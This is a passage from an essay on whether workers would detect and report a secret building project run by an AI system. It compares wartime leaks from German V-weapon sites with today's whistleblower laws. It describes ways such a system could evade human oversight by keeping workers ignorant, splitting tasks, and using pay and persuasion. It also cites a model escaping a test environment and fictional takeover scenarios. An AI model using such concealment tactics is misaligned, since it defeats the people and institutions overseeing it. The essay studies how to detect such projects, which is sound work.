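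Robots could shorten the period in which an AI system needs people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even $18 is less than the pigeon counter's pay. The main obstacle is that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

A project that replaced its builders with robots would at first need more people to make, transport and repair the robots, and some of these workers could report unusual orders. Baker and colleagues expect that people may still build and maintain data centres even after AI has replaced the engineers who develop the models.

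These replies hold only for a time. If robots can eventually make and repair other robots, the first premise fails, and protecting whistleblowers would not help at a site with no workers. Before then, partial automation would make leaks less likely, since a smaller crew has fewer people who might talk. The authorities could rely more on technical checks, such as measuring the power that AI chips use, but Baker and colleagues think states could get around these checks until more research is done.

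### What the workers would understand

The Organisation Todt's workers knew they were helping the German war effort, even if some could not tell what a particular building was for. Someone working for an AI system might not know who they were helping. A labourer takes instructions from a foreman, whose firm has a client, and that client may be an ordinary-sounding company whose messages are written by an AI system.

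Some new laws make this kind of ignorance less likely. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that California has passed a law that stops employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. A secret project might ignore both laws, but an ordinary building firm working for it would have less reason to.

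The ski sites are the closest wartime parallel, because a worker could describe one accurately without knowing that it would launch flying bombs. An AI system could keep its workers even more ignorant. René Duchez, Henri Brunet and André Comps got hold of plans because the Germans needed people to draw, copy and store them. If an AI system does the design work and keeps the accounts, people may see only the instructions for their own part of the job. The authorities would then have no access to the kind of documents that made some of the best wartime reports valuable.

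The system could also split the work so finely that nobody saw anything alarming. This is harder to do with a large building, because the parts have to fit together. The contractor pouring the foundations has to know their size, and the electricity company has to know how much power to supply. Hiring strangers through a website also puts many of the pieces in one company's records. RentAHuman's staff could in principle look through all the ads, as Brunet could look through the plans that came to his workshop. But Y Combinator lists a team of three, who could hardly read 11,000 ads carefully.

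Splitting the work can also cause mistakes. The compass problem at the *Wasserwerk* bunkers arose because the designers did not know what the bunkers were for. An AI system that did the designing itself would avoid that mistake, but if it kept the builders ignorant of the purpose, they could not warn it when conditions on the ground made the plan unworkable.

Workers do not have to work out a project's purpose themselves if someone else is comparing their reports. The report of trenches at Watten was useful to the British before they knew what the trenches were for, but they were already looking for unusual building work in northern France. A report of a large concrete hall is much less likely to be followed up if nobody is looking for one.

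### Why anyone would speak up

Many people in occupied France wanted the Germans to lose, whereas well-paid builders may have nothing against their client. Pay could therefore keep an AI system's workers quieter than the Organisation Todt's were. Pay worked fairly well for the Germans too, but the hated labour service probably drove some young people into the networks. An employer who used only money would not create that resentment.

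Forethought also lists persuasion among the skills in which advanced AI might surpass people. A system that spoke to every worker each day could try to answer their doubts one at a time, which no OT foreman had time to do.

Bribery and persuasion would prevent leaks only if they worked on everyone who learned too much, including people who had left the job. A worker who understood the project might fear for his family, and that fear could outweigh a good wage. The draft treaty makes a similar point, that people doing secret AI research may themselves be worried about the danger.

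A few AI company employees have already given up a lot to speak out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the story reached the press. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

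These cases show that good pay does not silence everyone, but thirteen people were a tiny share of the two companies' staff. Nobody can count the employees who were worried but kept quiet, a problem Hagen also found in studies of exposed conspiracies. The signatories also understood the technology far better than a builder would, so they had a clearer idea of what to fear.

The authorities can also offer whistleblowers financial rewards, as Baker and colleagues suggest. There is some precedent in American finance, where a Securities and Exchange Commission whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the European rules. But insiders at a bank may find it easier to recognise fraud than builders would to recognise a dangerous AI project.

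Investigators can also get hired themselves instead of waiting for a worker to come forward. A network could get an agent like Comps into an OT office because the Germans needed draughtsmen, and a project that hired strangers online might find it even harder to keep investigators out. The Ars Technica reporter joined RentAHuman without much trouble, but as Hollard's agents knew, getting hired only helps if the job leads to the right place.

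### Whom they could tell, and whether the law protects them

In a democracy, a worker who wants to report something can photograph the site with his phone and call the police or a newspaper that evening, without needing a contact in a secret network. Information from the OT's sites might take weeks to reach London, if the worker could find a way to send it at all. Faster and easier reporting is probably the greatest advantage the authorities would have over the wartime Allies.

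A worker may still lose his job for reporting, so the legal protection matters. The rules differ a good deal in whom they protect and what those people may report:

| Rule | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | Employees in any industry | Breaches of the law |
| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models | Breaches of SB 53; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks |
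| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Proposed amendment to a US defence bill | AI companies' employees and contractors | "Substantial and specific" dangers, even if nothing illegal has happened |

SB 53 is the most specific of the laws already in force. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Some AI-directed projects would fit that description, but a worker might find it very hard to judge whether the potential harm met the threshold.

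SB 53 does not protect contractors. Legislators removed them from an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, about one two-hundredth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, although an employee can also sue for damages. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

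These protections mainly cover people inside AI companies. A bricklayer on an AI-directed project would probably work for a building firm, so SB 53 would not help him. California's general law would protect him if he was an employee and had reasonable cause to believe something illegal was going on. Someone who took a single job through a website would probably have no protection under either law.

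As of August 2026 the United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced one in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government.

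The EU directive comes closer to covering the whole chain of firms on a building site, and it protects colleagues and relatives who might be punished for someone's report. But Koivula and Koch point out that some member states have not implemented it properly, and that it excludes national security matters. A secret project for an army could therefore fall outside it.

People in a police state would face a problem more like that of the OT's workers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes asylum for whistleblowers and reporting methods that would withstand intense state surveillance. Together, these would be something like a wartime network set up in advance.

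### The 300-worker site again

The effect of an easier route can be worked into the earlier example. On a site with 300 workers, one in 50 wanted to report and one in 20 of those had a route, which gave each worker a 0.1% chance of getting a report out. Suppose that the only change is that everyone now has a route. Each worker's chance rises to 2%, and the chance that at least one of them reports becomes

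1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

compared with 26% before. Even on a site with forty workers, it would be about 55% instead of 4%.

These results are too optimistic for an AI-directed project because the OT's workers knew whom they were helping. Here the workers might all miss the danger for the same reason. If there is only a 10% chance that the site shows them anything alarming, the chance of a report is also about 10%:

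0.1 × (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

Adding another thousand workers would barely raise the chance of a leak if they all saw the same harmless-looking building. During the war, information from a whole site could go unreported because nobody there had contact with an intelligence network. Workers on an AI-directed project would all have phones but may have no reason to report anything.

### Whether anyone would believe them and act

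A labourer who told the police that an AI system was running his building site might well sound like a crank. He would do better to describe what he had seen without trying to explain it. Such a claim is less far-fetched than it once was, however. Singer and colleagues note that risks from advanced AI that used to be hypothetical are now documented, including cases in which models accessed outside databases without permission.

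Officials could check a report much as London did. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite pictures and suppliers' records, though only to supplement stronger methods. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives people who work with AI providers an anonymous inbox where officials can ask them follow-up questions. London could seldom question a labourer again, and when it did, the answer might take weeks.

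Acting on the report could be harder. LawAI finds it unclear what would happen after a report under SB 53. The state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the Commission should tell whistleblowers who use its tool what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials can act sooner, but three months is long compared with the two weeks or so in which the Germans could finish a modified V-1 site.

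An AI-directed building site would be easier to stop than one in occupied France. If the authorities controlled the area, they could send inspectors or cut off the power. The informant would not have to fear that his report would get his colleagues bombed, as a report from Watten could.

That assumes an outside power is willing to act. The OT's workers could report to the Allies, whom the Germans did not control. In some of Forethought's scenarios the head of state is behind the plot, so a report to the government might go to the people responsible. Courts, the press or another country might still act, and Forethought recommends spreading oversight among several institutions so that no small group can block them all. This would work best if the institutions were in place before anyone needed them.

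*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, illustrates how a leak could convince people and still not stop a project. An insider gives a newspaper a memo showing that the leading company's AI may be working against its makers. The public is outraged, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. In one of the two endings, the committee votes to carry on, and the AI systems later build up a robot economy with the government's approval.

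*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that doesn't require a secret project. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, and that they could stop serving those interests as AI takes over that work. Everyone involved might be acting legally and openly, so a worker who accurately described the whole process to a newspaper might tell readers nothing new.
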